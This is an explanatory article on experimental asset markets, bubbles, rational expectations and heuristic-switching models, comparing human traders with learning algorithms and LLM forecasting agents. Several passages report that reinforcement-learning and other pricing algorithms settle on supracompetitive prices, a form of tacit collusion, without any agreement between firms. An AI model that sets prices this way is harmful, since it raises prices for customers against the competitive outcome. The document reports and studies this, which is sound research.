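# Do AI agents in markets converge to equilibrium or amplify bubbles?

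## Equilibrium, bubbles and learning traders

Computer programs trade shares and set prices for petrol and online goods, and many of them adjust their behaviour based on past results. When several programs trade in the same market, each reacts to prices that the others helped to set. Economists study these interactions using laboratory experiments with students, simulated traders and records from real markets, and their evidence distinguishes three outcomes. Prices may settle at the level predicted by textbook theory, which is the value of future dividends for a share and the price competing sellers would charge for a litre of petrol. Sellers' programs may arrive at prices above the competitive level and stay there without any agreement between the firms. Or traders may chase trends, buying because the price has risen and pushing it higher until it collapses.

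A price can be in equilibrium and still be far too high, so we can't judge these outcomes as good or bad by whether they are equilibria. Most of the definitions below make this point precise.

### What a share is worth

An asset's fundamental value is the value today of its expected future payments, discounted at the interest rate. Cars Hommes and colleagues designed a laboratory market that *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) reran with language models. In this market, a share pays an average dividend of 3 guilders every period, forever, and money in the bank earns 5% per period. The share's fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60 guilders, because 60 guilders in the bank would also earn 3 guilders a period. A bubble is a sustained rise in the price well above fundamental value, though how far above and for how long varies between studies.

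Participants in these experiments do not trade. They forecast the price, and a computer trades on their forecasts. Bao, Hennequin and colleagues (2019), in *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments*, derive the resulting price from a simple comparison. Someone who buys a share today will hold, one period later, the share and a dividend; the same money in the bank would have grown by 5%. The larger the expected advantage of the share, the more shares a trader wants. If traders can only buy from one another, purchases and sales must cancel, and they cancel at the price where traders on average expect no advantage either way:

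price today = (average forecast of tomorrow's price + dividend) / (1 + interest rate)

Suppose everyone forecasts 63, which is 3 guilders above fundamental value. The price today is then (63 + 3)/1.05 = 62.86, or 2.86 above fundamental value, so the error in the price is about 95% of the shared forecast error. This fraction is 1/(1 + interest rate), so low interest rates make errors more self-fulfilling. At 25% interest, the fraction would be only 80%. It is the same for large and small errors. If all participants enter 1000, the highest forecast the experiment accepts, the price is about 955, as Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes (2012) point out in *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments*.

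The missing 5% pulls the price back towards 60, but only weakly. If traders expect the last price they saw to continue, a gap between the price and 60 takes about 14 periods to halve. Trend-following can easily overcome this pull. If the price rises from 60 to 63 and every forecaster predicts the last price plus 1.3 times the latest change, the next three prices are 66.57, 70.68 and 75.26. If the forecasters add only 0.4 times the change, the price rises slowly to 64.19 and then falls back. Bao and colleagues simulated both rules over 50 periods and found that the price converged to fundamental value under the weaker rule and swung ever more widely around it under the stronger one.

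Participants who can calculate that the share is worth 60, by dividing the dividend of 3 by the interest rate of 0.05, may still follow a trend because they are paid for forecasting the price accurately, and the price depends on what the others forecast. Suppose five participants keep forecasting 80 and one keeps forecasting 60. The price stays at 75.87. A perfect forecast earns 1300 points and a miss of 7 guilders or more earns nothing, so the five earn about 848 points each per period, while the sixth, who is right about the share's value, earns zero. Hüsler and colleagues compare the task to Keynes's beauty contest, in which judges bet on one another's taste.

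### Producers and investors

The share market is a positive feedback market, which means that higher price forecasts raise the price. In a negative feedback market, such as a crop market, higher forecasts lower it. Farmers must sow before they know what price the harvest will fetch. If they expect a high price, they sow more, and the resulting glut drives the price down.

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, built one market of each kind and made them alike in everything except the direction of the effect. Leaving out a small random shock, the two rules are:

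producers: price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast)

investors: price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3)

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60 in both markets. If everyone forecasts 63, the price is 62.86 in the investors' market, as before, but 57.14 in the producers' market. Both forecasts are 3 guilders above the equilibrium price, but the producers miss the actual price by 5.86 guilders and the investors by 0.14.

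What happens next depends on how forecasters respond to their errors. If they move halfway from their old forecast to the price they have just seen, the producers' forecast goes from 63 to 60.07, which is nearly perfect, while the investors' forecast goes from 63 to 62.93. If they simply expect the last price again, both markets close the gap at the same slow rate, with the producers' price alternating above and below 60 and the investors' price falling gradually towards it. How quickly a market with negative feedback settles therefore depends on the forecasting rule too. Averaging removes the large errors that negative feedback produces, whereas the small errors under positive feedback give forecasters little reason to change their forecasts. When Heemeijer and colleagues put people into the two markets, the producers' price soon settled near 60 and the investors' price did not.

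### Rational expectations, and bubbles that satisfy them

The standard benchmark for forecasts comes from Muth (1961), whose *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* starts from a farmers' market much like the one above. Muth proposed that firms' expectations "are essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". Individual forecasts can be wrong and can differ from one another, but they scatter around the average outcome that the market's true workings imply, given what people know.

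Muth argued that the pursuit of profit would bring firms' average expectation into line with the theory. If the theory predicted prices better than the firms did, an insider who knew it could speculate in inventories of the good, run a better firm or sell forecasts, and this opportunity would vanish only when the average expectation matched the theory. The argument is strong for producers who expect a price of 63 and get 57.14, but much weaker in the share market. An insider who knows the share is worth 60 and sells it short at 62.86 gains only 0.14 guilders per period while the others keep forecasting 63, and loses money if they become more optimistic.

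Muth also added the condition that individual errors cancel out in the average only if they are not strongly correlated. Hommes (2013), in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, treats this condition as central, because people in positive feedback experiments quickly agree on the same wrong price, and the realized price then comes out close to their forecast. The condition matters at least as much for machines, since a thousand copies of one program are likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

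Even perfectly rational expectations do not guarantee a price of 60. The price can also follow the path p = 60 + c(1.05)^t, where t counts periods and c is any positive number. If everyone uses this formula to forecast tomorrow's price, the pricing equation gives a price today of (60 + c(1.05)^(t+1) + 3)/1.05 = 63/1.05 + c(1.05)^t = 60 + c(1.05)^t. This is the price on the path, so every forecast is correct. With c = 15, the share price starts at 75 and rises to 75.75 after one period. The owner receives a dividend of 3 and a gain of 0.75, a return of 5% on 75, which is the same as the bank pays. After fifty periods the price is 232, even though all the forecasts have been correct.

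Hirano and Toda (2024), in *Rational Bubbles*, describe a rational bubble as speculation backed by nothing: buyers pay more than the dividends are worth because they expect to resell to someone who will do the same. To rule out such bubbles, a theorist must add the condition that the present value of the resale price shrinks to zero as the resale moves further into the future. Duffy (2019), in the lecture slides *Asset Pricing Experiments*, explains that a known end date also rules them out, because nobody overpays in the last period, so nobody overpays in the one before, and so on back to the start. A known ceiling on the price works in a similar way. Duffy adds that a bubble that might burst must grow faster while it lasts, to compensate its holders for the risk. For example, if holders require a 5% return per period and face a 10% chance each period of losing the whole excess over the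 dividend value, that excess must grow by 1.05/0.9 − 1, or nearly 17%, in each period it survives.

Rational bubbles are probably not a good description of real shares. Hirano and Toda show that no rational bubble can exist if the ratio of price to dividend settles at a constant. Drawing on older results, they also show that none can exist on an asset whose dividends make up a noticeable part of the whole economy's income. Rational bubbles are more useful as a benchmark. In an experiment without crash risk, a rational bubble can grow only at the interest rate, so if that rate is 5% a period and the excess of price over fundamental value grows faster, the forecasters were extrapolating.

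### When firms set prices

In the second family of studies, the agents are sellers, and the central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. It is closely related to rational expectations, which QuantEcon, a collection of online economics lectures, also builds from a "best-response" mapping. This mapping gives the best output for a single firm, given the industry's average output.

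Suppose two firms sell the same product to 100 customers, who buy from whichever firm is cheaper, and each unit costs 10 to make. If both charge 14, they split the customers and earn 200 each. If one drops its price to 13.99, it takes all the customers and earns 399. Both firms have this incentive to undercut at any shared price above 10, so if they compete only once, the equilibrium price (the one-shot price) equals cost, as Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. When the products differ somewhat, each firm keeps some loyal customers and the one-shot price is above cost. In either case, a supracompetitive price is one above the one-shot price.

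If the same firms meet every day, a price cut today can reduce a firm's profit tomorrow. Suppose each of two firms charges 14 as long as the other does, but charges 10 for ever once the other has cheated. Write d for the value today of one unit of profit tomorrow. Keeping to 14 is worth 200 × (1 + d + d² + …) = 200/(1 − d), while cheating brings just under 400 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to 14 is therefore worth more if d is at least 1/2. For n firms the threshold is 1 − 1/n, which is 2/3 for three firms and 0.9 for ten. It rises with n because each firm has a smaller share to lose and more customers to take from its rivals. The threat to charge 10 is credible because, once each firm expects the other to charge 10, neither can earn more by charging a different price.

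For two firms, a d of 1/2 corresponds to an interest rate of 100% per period. Sellers who reprice every hour or every day face far lower rates per period, so impatience will rarely stop them from colluding. Reaching such an arrangement without talking is harder. Theory offers little help with this, because once d is large enough, every price from cost up to the monopoly price can be an equilibrium. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economists cannot predict which one an industry will reach.

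High prices alone do not show that firms have reached any of these equilibria. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that always charging a high price is not an equilibrium, because a rival could undercut it without penalty. Researchers therefore force one program to cut its price for a single period and watch the reaction. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) treats a price war followed by a return to the old price as the signature of tacit collusion. In Frick's simulations of two learning sellers, the forced cut did not raise the seller's profit in 36% of the tests. In most of the others the gain was tiny, so those programs were giving up very little profit by keeping prices high, but no threat of punishment held their prices up. High prices can also arise without a learned threat. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites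 work in which a firm commits to a rule that responds to its rival's current price and that it cannot soon change, so the rival has to plan around the rule.

In both families of studies, a price can be in equilibrium without being efficient. Economists call a share price efficient if it reflects fundamental value; the counterpart for a product is the competitive price. The path 60 + c(1.05)^t is an equilibrium but is not efficient, and the same is true of a price of 14 guilders backed by the threat of a price war. Some common tests cannot detect the difference. Sargent describes how rational expectations led to the efficient-markets theory, in which share prices, adjusted for dividends and discounting, move unpredictably. A share on a rational bubble path passes that test because nobody can expect to beat the bank's interest rate by buying or selling it. Trend-chasing differs from a rational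 bubble because its forecasts are systematically wrong, and traders could do better by changing them.

### Rule-followers, reinforcement learners and language models

The simplest agents are fixed-rule algorithms. A programmer specifies what to do in every situation, for example "forecast the last price plus 1.3 times the latest change" or "charge one cent less than the cheapest rival". Such a program never improves on its own, and anyone who knows the other traders' rules can work out its behaviour on paper. The mix of rules can still adapt when owners drop rules that lose money or when a simulation lets successful rules spread. Fixed rules can also act within fractions of a second, which matters for crashes.

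A reinforcement learner starts with no rule and no knowledge of economics. It observes a situation, tries an action, receives a reward such as the period's profit, and shifts towards actions that have earned high rewards. Q-learning, the method in most pricing studies, keeps a table of estimates of how good each action is in each situation. In the standard set-up, which Frick describes, each of two sellers chooses among 15 prices and remembers only the last pair of prices, so its table has 225 situations × 15 prices = 3,375 entries to fill in by trial and error. Frick's own sellers use a newer actor-critic method, in which one neural network estimates how good each price is and another picks the price, so one observation also informs the estimates for neighbouring prices. Where learners end up depends heavily on the method. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) surveys programs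 that do, over time, at least as well as the best single fixed choice would have done. Some families of these programs provably reach the one-shot equilibrium, while other natural designs tend to end up with prices above it, some because they learn to retaliate and some because of statistical error. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies this kind of statistical error in sellers that fit a wrong model of demand and then set the price that looks best under it.

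An LLM agent is a large language model that receives instructions and market data and repeatedly responds with a forecast, a trade or a price. Saxena and colleagues gave each agent the instructions that the original study's human participants had read, and then in every period the past prices, its own past forecasts and its earnings. The agent wrote a short justification followed by a number, and it could see its two previous answers. The model is not retrained during the experiment, so it can adapt only through the text it receives. Unlike a Q-learner, it also starts with a great deal of prior knowledge, sometimes including knowledge of the experiment itself. Of the 15 models tested, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could identify the original study from its instructions, though none could give the height of its bubbles. All these models are older than the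 best ones of late 2026. In single-model markets, where six copies of one model forecast together, Gemini 3 Flash forecast 60 in every period, while o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in every run.

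## People in laboratory markets

In a real stock market nobody knows the fundamental value, so economists can disagree for decades about whether a price rise was a bubble. In a laboratory, the experimenters choose the dividends, so they can compare every price of a share with its fundamental value. Participants either trade shares with one another for money or, as in the market described above, only forecast the price while a computer trades for them.

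### Trading a share of known value

*Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988) introduced the trading design. As Duffy describes it, nine to twelve traders start with different mixes of cash and shares of equal expected value, and usually trade for 15 periods. The market is a double auction, in which anyone can post an offer to buy or sell at any moment and anyone else can accept it. At the end of each period, every share pays a dividend, which the experimenters draw at random from a list all the traders have seen.

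*Nonspeculative Bubbles Revisited* (Tucker and Xu, 2024) uses a typical list of possible dividends, 0, 8, 28 or 60 francs, all equally likely, so the average is 24 francs. After the fifteenth dividend the share is worthless. Its fundamental value therefore starts at 15 × 24 = 360 francs and falls by 24 each period, to 144 in period 10 and 24 in period 15.

If traders cared only about dividends, the price would follow these steps down. Williams and colleagues instead saw a bubble followed by a crash in 14 of 22 experiments. When traders posted as many bids as offers in one period, the average price fell in the next period by about the expected dividend, as theory predicts, but when bids outnumbered offers, it fell by less or rose. Williams and colleagues took the surplus bids as a sign that traders hoped to resell at a profit.

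The pattern has been easy to reproduce, and *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* covers 33 published articles and 25 working papers that use the design. In Tucker and Xu's five standard markets, the average price was above fundamental value throughout, and in the last third of the periods it exceeded the maximum possible total of the remaining dividends. With five periods left, for example, that maximum is 5 × 60 = 300 francs, so a buyer who pays more can profit only by reselling.

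### Confusion or speculation

Few shares lose a fixed part of their value every few minutes, so participants may have misunderstood this one. Kirchler, Huber and Stöckl tested that explanation in 2012, in an experiment that Duffy summarises. They also suspected that cash contributed to the bubbles, because traders in the original design can spend their dividends on more shares, so the money available per share grows while the share's value shrinks. The researchers varied the two features separately. In some markets the share had a constant value, because its dividends of +5 and −5 averaged zero and only a final payment mattered. Some markets paid dividends into an account that traders could not use to buy shares. The combination of a falling value and growing cash caused the bubbles. In another version the value still fell, but participants were told that the share belonged to a gold mine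 that would be empty after ten periods, and this also eliminated the bubbles. The mine story only explained why the value fell, so many traders in the original design had probably not understood that their share was losing value.

Lei, Noussair and Plott had already pointed to mistakes as a cause of bubbles in 2001. They split participants into buyers, who could never resell, and sellers, who could never buy. A buyer who cannot resell has no reason to pay more than the dividends will bring, but bubbles still formed. Their study had only three markets of this kind, so Tucker and Xu ran nine more. By period 7, the average price was above 540 francs, the most that a share's remaining dividends could pay, although those dividends were worth only 216 francs on average. The price stayed above the maximum until the end. Tucker and Xu nevertheless doubt that this rules out speculation as the cause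 of ordinary bubbles. The restrictions may themselves push prices up, because buyers start with cash and no shares and can only buy, and every sale leaves fewer shares and less cash in the market.

Traders can also understand what the share is worth and still doubt that the others do. Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa (2013), in *It is not just confusion!*, compared the first price forecasts of people trading with five other humans with those of people trading with five computer traders. Uncertainty about the other traders and the participants' own limited reasoning contributed equally to the gap between the median forecast and fundamental value. The uncertainty had its largest effect on participants with a perfect score on a short reasoning test, and no significant effect on those with low scores. Confusion therefore explains part of the bubbles in this design, but uncertainty about the other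 traders gave the people least likely to be confused a reason to forecast high prices.

### Forecasting a share whose value never changes

Hommes and his co-authors removed both the falling value and the trading from their markets, which usually had six forecasters. Hommes (2010) writes in *The Heterogeneous Expectations Hypothesis* that participants can see past prices and their own past forecasts and earnings. They know whether higher forecasts raise or lower the price, but not the pricing equation or the others' forecasts.

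*Coordination of Expectations in Asset Pricing Experiments* (2005) included computerised traders alongside people. These robots always expected fundamental value, and their share of the market grew as the price moved away from it. Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra used the same kind of robots in *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles* (2024), where they make up about 5% of the market when the price is twice fundamental value and 36% when it is ten times as high. The 2005 experiment also did not accept forecasts above 100. According to Duffy, its price converged in some groups, either steadily or in waves, and moved away from fundamental value in others.

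*Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (2008) studied markets without robots, in which participants could forecast any price up to 1000. Bao and colleagues report that five of the six markets produced large bubbles, with prices as high as fifteen times the fundamental value of 60. The 2005 markets had both robots and a lower forecast limit, so it is unclear from the comparison which of them had held prices down. The bubbles grew much faster than the interest rate, so they were not rational bubbles.

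The bubbles ended when forecasts reached the limit of 1000. A limit can reverse a trend because once everyone forecasts 1000, the price stops rising at about 955. Trend-followers then forecast 955, which lowers the price to 913. If they extrapolate that fall by the factor of 1.3 used earlier, the next three prices are 819, 667 and 451.

### Producers and investors in the laboratory

In earlier comparisons of crop and share markets, participants forecast the crop price one period ahead but the share price two periods ahead, so either the feedback or the forecast horizon could have caused the difference in results. In *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009), Heemeijer and colleagues asked everyone for the next price only. They divided 78 people, mostly students, into thirteen groups of six. Six groups advised producers and seven advised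 investors, each for 50 periods, under the two pricing rules given above.

The investors' advisers reached agreement first. By period 4, a majority in every such group was forecasting within 5% of the actual price, while the producers' advisers took until period 8. But the investors' prices kept moving in slow waves around 60, and in two groups they stayed mostly above it. The producers' prices were close to 60 by the time their advisers agreed, and they stayed there. Heemeijer and colleagues tested over many stretches of the experiment whether the average price differed from 60. The test rejected an average of 60 in 7% of cases for the producers, hardly more than chance would give, and in 98.5% for the investors. Even the producers' markets did not fully match rational expectations, since their prices often varied more than the random shocks alone could explain.

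Apart from a spike caused by one disastrous forecast, the investors' markets had no price movements as large as those in the 2008 markets. The forecasting horizon may be the reason. Suppose the price has been rising by 3 guilders a period. Someone who expects this to continue adds 3 to the last price when forecasting the next one. In the 2008 markets, participants had to forecast two periods beyond the last price they had seen, so the same belief would lead them to add 6. Under the pricing equation, adding the latest change once produces waves that slowly die out, while adding it twice produces explosive growth.

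### Why people agree on a wrong price

Forecasters can miss the price because they disagree with one another or because they all miss it in the same direction. Heemeijer and colleagues separate the two by splitting the average squared error of a group's forecasts:

average squared error = dispersion error + common error

The dispersion error is the average squared distance between the individual forecasts and the group's mean forecast. The common error is the squared distance between that mean and the actual price.

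Suppose three people forecast 62 and three forecast 64. The mean is 63 and every forecast is 1 guilder away from it, so the dispersion error is 1. In the investors' market the price is 62.86 and the common error is only 0.02. In the producers' market the price is 57.14 and the common error is 34.3. With the same six forecasts, the investors' market therefore has a small error that comes mostly from disagreement, while the producers' market has a large error that is mostly shared.

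If six people made independent errors around the actual price, most of these would cancel in the mean, and the common error would be about one-sixth of the total. Heemeijer and colleagues found that the common error averaged more than 60% of the total in both kinds of market, and nearly 80% among the producers. These figures exclude periods with obvious slips, such as typing errors. Including those periods lowers the shares to 45% for the investors and 55% for the producers, still far above one-sixth.

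The common share can be large even when a group has settled close to the fundamental value of 60. The random shock in the price adds the same error to everyone's forecast, and once the producers' forecasts were all near 60, this shock made up much of the remaining error. The formula also compares forecasts with the actual price, not the fundamental value. Heemeijer and colleagues therefore counted separately how many forecasts lay within 5% of 60. After the opening periods, nearly all forecasts in the producers' markets did. Far fewer did in the investors' markets, although nearly all were within 5% of the actual price.

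Participants could not see each other's forecasts, so they could coordinate only through the price. They all saw the same price history, and simple rules that used the last few prices described most of their forecasts well. Such rules produce similar forecasts. Hommes (2013), in *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria*, calls shared forecasts like these almost self-fulfilling in a share market. Anyone who departs from them earns less, like the lone forecaster of 60 in the earlier example.

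The two groups also reacted differently to price changes. In all seven investors' markets, forecasts changed more from one period to the next than prices did, as we would expect if people were extrapolating trends. In five of the six producers' markets, forecasts changed less than prices did.

Anufriev and colleagues provide more direct evidence that extrapolation causes the bubbles, because they changed how people forecast without changing how the market worked. When participants had little time for each decision, most used simple rules that started from the last price and ignored the trend. Prices then varied less and stayed closer to fundamental value than in markets where people had time to think.

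### Larger groups and warnings

Large groups can also produce bubbles, although one reckless forecaster has less effect on the price than in a group of six. If errors were independent, the mean of 100 forecasts would typically miss by only a tenth as much as a single forecast. Bao and colleagues ran seven markets with 21 to 32 participants each, and six of them produced large bubbles, which formed even faster than in the groups of six. For *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments*, Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans (2019) connected laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia to form six markets of 92 to 104 people. The price rose to more than ten times fundamental value in two of these markets, while three others were fairly stable. These results don't establish whether bubbles are rarer in large groups than in small ones.

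The forecasters' predictions differed widely at first but soon converged, often on a price away from fundamental value. They spread out again as a bubble grew and differed most after the crash, when nobody seemed to know what to expect.

Hommes and colleagues also tried to break up the agreement. Whenever the price was more than three times fundamental value, each participant had a 25% chance of seeing a message that experts considered the market overvalued. Those who saw it raised their forecasts significantly less than others in the same market. The messages ended the bubble before it reached the upper limit in six of eight small groups, but in only one of three large ones.

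These participants earned money for matching the price, whereas real investors earn it by trading. Hommes and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that paid participants according to their trading results and also produced large bubbles.

### Experience and professional traders

Most participants trade in such a market only once, and they might learn from a crash if they traded again. In four of 26 experiments by Williams and colleagues, the price settled early near fundamental value, and all four used experienced traders. Porter and Smith, in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, concluded that only experience shared by the whole group had so far led to trading at fundamental value. Later studies mostly found that bubbles disappear when an identical market is repeated a few times.

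Bubbles returned when experienced traders entered a market that was not identical to their first. Duffy describes a 2008 experiment in which Hussam and colleagues took traders who had been through one market and mixed them into new groups. They changed the possible dividends from 0, 8, 28 and 60 to 0, 1, 28 and 98, halved the number of shares and doubled the cash.

*Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* (Kopányi-Peuker and Weber, 2018; final version 2021) found that bubbles can persist even when people repeat an identical market. The share paid 0 or 10 points with equal probability, and the interest rate was 4%, so it was worth 5/0.04 = 125 points. Groups of six went through the same market three times, either trading or forecasting. They knew that each round would last between 25 and 40 periods, but not exactly how long. Some groups learned before the start that the experimenters would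 value the share at 125 points when the round ended, some learned it after the first round, and some had to work it out.

Kopányi-Peuker and Weber counted a bubble when the average price over a whole round was at least twice fundamental value. This is a strict test, because a short, sharp bubble can fail it. The number of markets that met it hardly fell:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
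| Trading (25 markets) | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| Forecasting (24 markets) | 21 | 24 | 24 |

The bubbles also started earlier in the later rounds. Traders who knew the value from the beginning learned somewhat, but slowly. Bubbles appeared in all nine of their markets in the first round and in six in the third, while the average price fell from 583 to 500, which is still four times fundamental value. Someone who holds a share at that price gives up 20 points of interest per period for an expected dividend of 5, and loses 375 points if the round ends before they can resell.

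Kopányi-Peuker and Weber suspect that their traders learned less than those in earlier studies because the rounds were longer and open-ended. An uncertain end cannot explain this on its own, since Duffy, Jiang and Xie ran markets that could end after any period and found prices about 40% below fundamental value. Another possible explanation is the amount of cash. Each trader in Kopányi-Peuker and Weber's markets started with 5500 points in cash and three shares worth 375 points in total, a ratio of nearly 15 to 1. Tucker and Xu, whose markets had a ratio of 2.78, cite a series of studies in which more cash per share led to greater mispricing.

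Longer practice seems to help forecasters. Anufriev and colleagues ran their markets for about 150 periods, three times the usual number, and bubbles became smaller and less frequent even without time pressure. However, new bubbles occasionally formed in markets that had calmed down.

Most of these participants were students, and professionals might do better. Weitzel and colleagues tested this in 2020 by running markets with finance professionals. The professionals priced shares more accurately than students did, but they also produced bubbles when the market held a lot of cash. Outside the laboratory, professionals may have reasons to join a bubble. Bao and colleagues cite evidence that hedge-fund managers bought into the technology bubble of the late 1990s and got out before the crash, and that young mutual-fund managers chased the trend more than older ones did.

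## The heuristic-switching model

People in these experiments earned less when they forecast badly, which gave them a reason to switch forecasting rules, but switching can itself keep a price away from equilibrium forever. William Brock and Cars Hommes found this in models where agents move towards whichever rule has recently earned the most. It is more likely when agents respond strongly to profits. The result challenges the expectation that people would drop bad rules until the market settled. Milton Friedman made a similar argument about speculators in 1953, saying that traders who ignore fundamental value lose money to those who don't and eventually leave the market.

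### Paying for an accurate forecast

*A Rational Route to Randomness* (Brock and Hommes, 1997) starts with a crop market where farmers choose between two forecasts each season. They can use last season's price for free, or pay for a forecast that is exactly right. The accurate forecast costs money because it requires knowing how all the other farmers will forecast. *Heterogeneous Agent Models* (Hommes, 2005) gives an example in which it costs 1 per season. If every farmer in this market relies on last season's price, the price moves from one side of its equilibrium to the other each season, and the gap becomes 2.7 times as large each time. In the calmer producers' market of Heemeijer and colleagues, the same rule would slowly close the gap.

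Before subtracting the forecast's cost, farmers who use it earn more than the others by 0.675 times the square of the latest price change, so the free forecast is just as good when the price is steady. The paid forecast covers its cost only when the price has moved by more than 1.22.

Farmers look at the latest profits, net of costs, and the share using each rule follows this formula:

share of a rule = exp(β × its profit) / sum of exp(β × profit) over all rules

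The intensity of choice, β, measures how strongly agents respond to differences in profit. If one of two rules earned 1 more than the other, the share of agents using it is 50% when β is 0, 73% when β is 1 and 99.3% when β is 5.

### From a stable price to chaos

At the equilibrium price, the accurate forecast has no advantage and still costs 1, so only a fraction 1/(1 + e^β) of farmers buy it. The market is stable if this fraction is at least 31.5%, which requires β below about 0.78. Just above that value, the price alternates between a high and a low level. As β rises further, the pattern becomes more complicated and finally chaotic. In a chaotic market, the price never settles into a repeating cycle, and two markets that start almost identically soon follow very different paths, although nothing in the model is random.

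With β = 5, fewer than 1% of farmers buy the accurate forecast when the price has settled at equilibrium. If the price starts 0.10 above equilibrium, it moves to 0.26 below, then 0.68 above, then 1.22 below. The last swing is so large that the accurate forecast would have earned 2.44 more than the free one, well over its cost. The share of buyers jumps from 12% to 99.9%, and the next price is within 0.001 of equilibrium. The accurate forecast soon stops being worth its cost, farmers go back to the free one, and a new series of swings begins.

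Brock and Hommes call this a "rational" route to randomness because agents with a higher β choose their rules more strictly by profit. The instability depends on the cost of the accurate forecast. If the forecast is free, at least half the farmers use it and the price always converges. The price also converges if β is infinite, when all farmers switch at once and put it exactly on its equilibrium, but any small shock then starts the swings again.

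In 1998 Brock and Hommes applied the idea to a share market. In Hommes's example the interest rate is 10%. One group pays 1 per period for research and forecasts fundamental value. The other pays nothing and expects the gap between price and fundamental value to be 1.2 times the last gap it saw. The pricing equation then gives:

gap today = share of the second group × 1.2 × last gap / 1.1

The gap can grow only if the second group makes up more than 11/12 (about 92%) of the market. When the price is at fundamental value, research has a cost but no benefit, so the second group exceeds this threshold for β above about 2.4. The price then settles at a constant level above or below fundamental value. From a β of about 3.3 it cycles around such a level, and at higher values of β it becomes chaotic. Small random shocks can move the price between overpricing and underpricing.

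Fundamentalists can also fail to take over when their forecast is free. Hommes describes a market where they compete with optimists, who always expect a price somewhat above fundamental value, and pessimists, who expect one equally far below. When the price rises, optimists profit and other traders switch to their forecast. If β is high enough, the price cycles. As β grows without limit, the cycle approaches one that repeats every four periods, over which all three groups earn the same average profit, so none is driven out of the market, contrary to Friedman's argument.

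A fourth example combines these biases with extrapolation and produces irregular bubbles and crashes. Hommes tried to forecast its returns by searching the past for similar patterns. This worked well on the model without noise, but much less well once he added modest random shocks. So a share price can be very hard to predict even when simple rules keep pushing it away from fundamental value.

These models show what could happen for a given β, but not which value describes real people. The values also can't be compared across models, because β multiplies profits and so depends on the units used for profits.

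### Four rules from the laboratory

Anufriev and Hommes (2012), in *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments*, adapted the switching idea to the laboratory share markets to explain why groups in identical markets had such different results. In the 2005 experiment, the price converged steadily in two of the seven groups, kept oscillating in two, and oscillated less and less in another two. In the seventh, the price had steadied but then suddenly dropped, probably because someone who had been forecasting about 55 typed 5.25 instead of 55.25.

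For 63 of the 84 participants in that experiment, a formula using only the last price, the last price change and the person's own last forecast fitted well. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, later fitted a similar formula to language models. Anufriev and Hommes chose four rules of this simple kind:

| Rule | Forecast | If everyone used it |
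|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.65 × last price + 0.35 × own last forecast | Gap from 60 halves in about 22 periods |
| Weak trend | last price + 0.4 × last change | Gap halves in about 8 periods |
| Strong trend | last price + 1.3 × last change | Waves grow by about 11% per period |
| Anchoring and adjustment | 0.5 × (average of all past prices + last price) + last change | Waves slowly die out |

People who use the fourth rule start from an anchor, a rough idea of the normal price, and then add the latest change. Some participants' forecasts fitted a version of this rule that used the fundamental value of 60 in place of the average past price. If everyone used that version, the price would move in waves of about 8.4 periods, each somewhat smaller than the last. One of the groups with lasting waves came close to this, with about six waves in 50 periods. Small random shocks to the price can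 keep such waves from dying out.

Some participants clearly changed rules during the experiment. One forecast 60 for the first four periods, then began extrapolating the trend because the others expected lower prices and the price stayed well below 60. Another repeated the last price until period 24 and then switched to extrapolation. Saxena and colleagues report similar switches by some language models.

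### When trend-following destabilises the price

The third column of the table follows from the pricing equation. Write x for the gap between the price and 60, and suppose that everyone extrapolates the last change by a factor g. At 5% interest, the equation becomes:

x(t) = [(1 + g) × x(t−1) − g × x(t−2)] / 1.05

To see whether the gap shrinks, suppose that it changes by a constant factor λ each period. Substituting this into the equation gives:

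λ² − [(1 + g)/1.05] × λ + g/1.05 = 0

For g between about 0.64 and 1.56, the two solutions are complex numbers, so the price oscillates. The amplitude of the oscillations is multiplied by √(g/1.05) each period, so they shrink if g is below 1.05 and grow if it is above. For g below 0.64, both solutions are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the gap closes without oscillating. The fundamental price is therefore stable only if g is less than 1.05. For other interest rates, g must be less than 1 plus the rate.

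With g = 0.4, the larger solution is 0.919, so the gap eventually shrinks by about 8% per period. This is slow, but faster than if people expected the last price to continue, because forecasters who see the price falling back towards 60 expect it to fall a little further. With g = 1.3, the waves grow by a factor of √(1.3/1.05) = 1.113 per period. A full wave takes about 35 periods, and the swings become more than 40 times as large in that time. In practice, the limits on forecasts stop this growth.

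Anufriev and Hommes prove in an online appendix that the computerised fundamentalists in some of the 2005 markets do not change this threshold. The fundamentalists have almost no weight while the price is close to 60, so they restrain only large waves.

When people use different rules, stability depends on how many follow each one. In a market with only weak and strong trend-followers, stability depends on the average of their factors, which exceeds 1.05 once more than 72% are strong trend-followers. A market can therefore become unstable simply because people switch to the rule that has been forecasting best.

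### One round of switching

Anufriev and Hommes judge the rules by forecasting accuracy, since accuracy determined the participants' earnings. After each new price, every rule receives a score:

score = −(latest price − the rule's forecast of it)² + η × previous score

The scores then determine the shares:

new share = δ × old share + (1 − δ) × exp(β × score) / sum of exp(β × score) over the four rules

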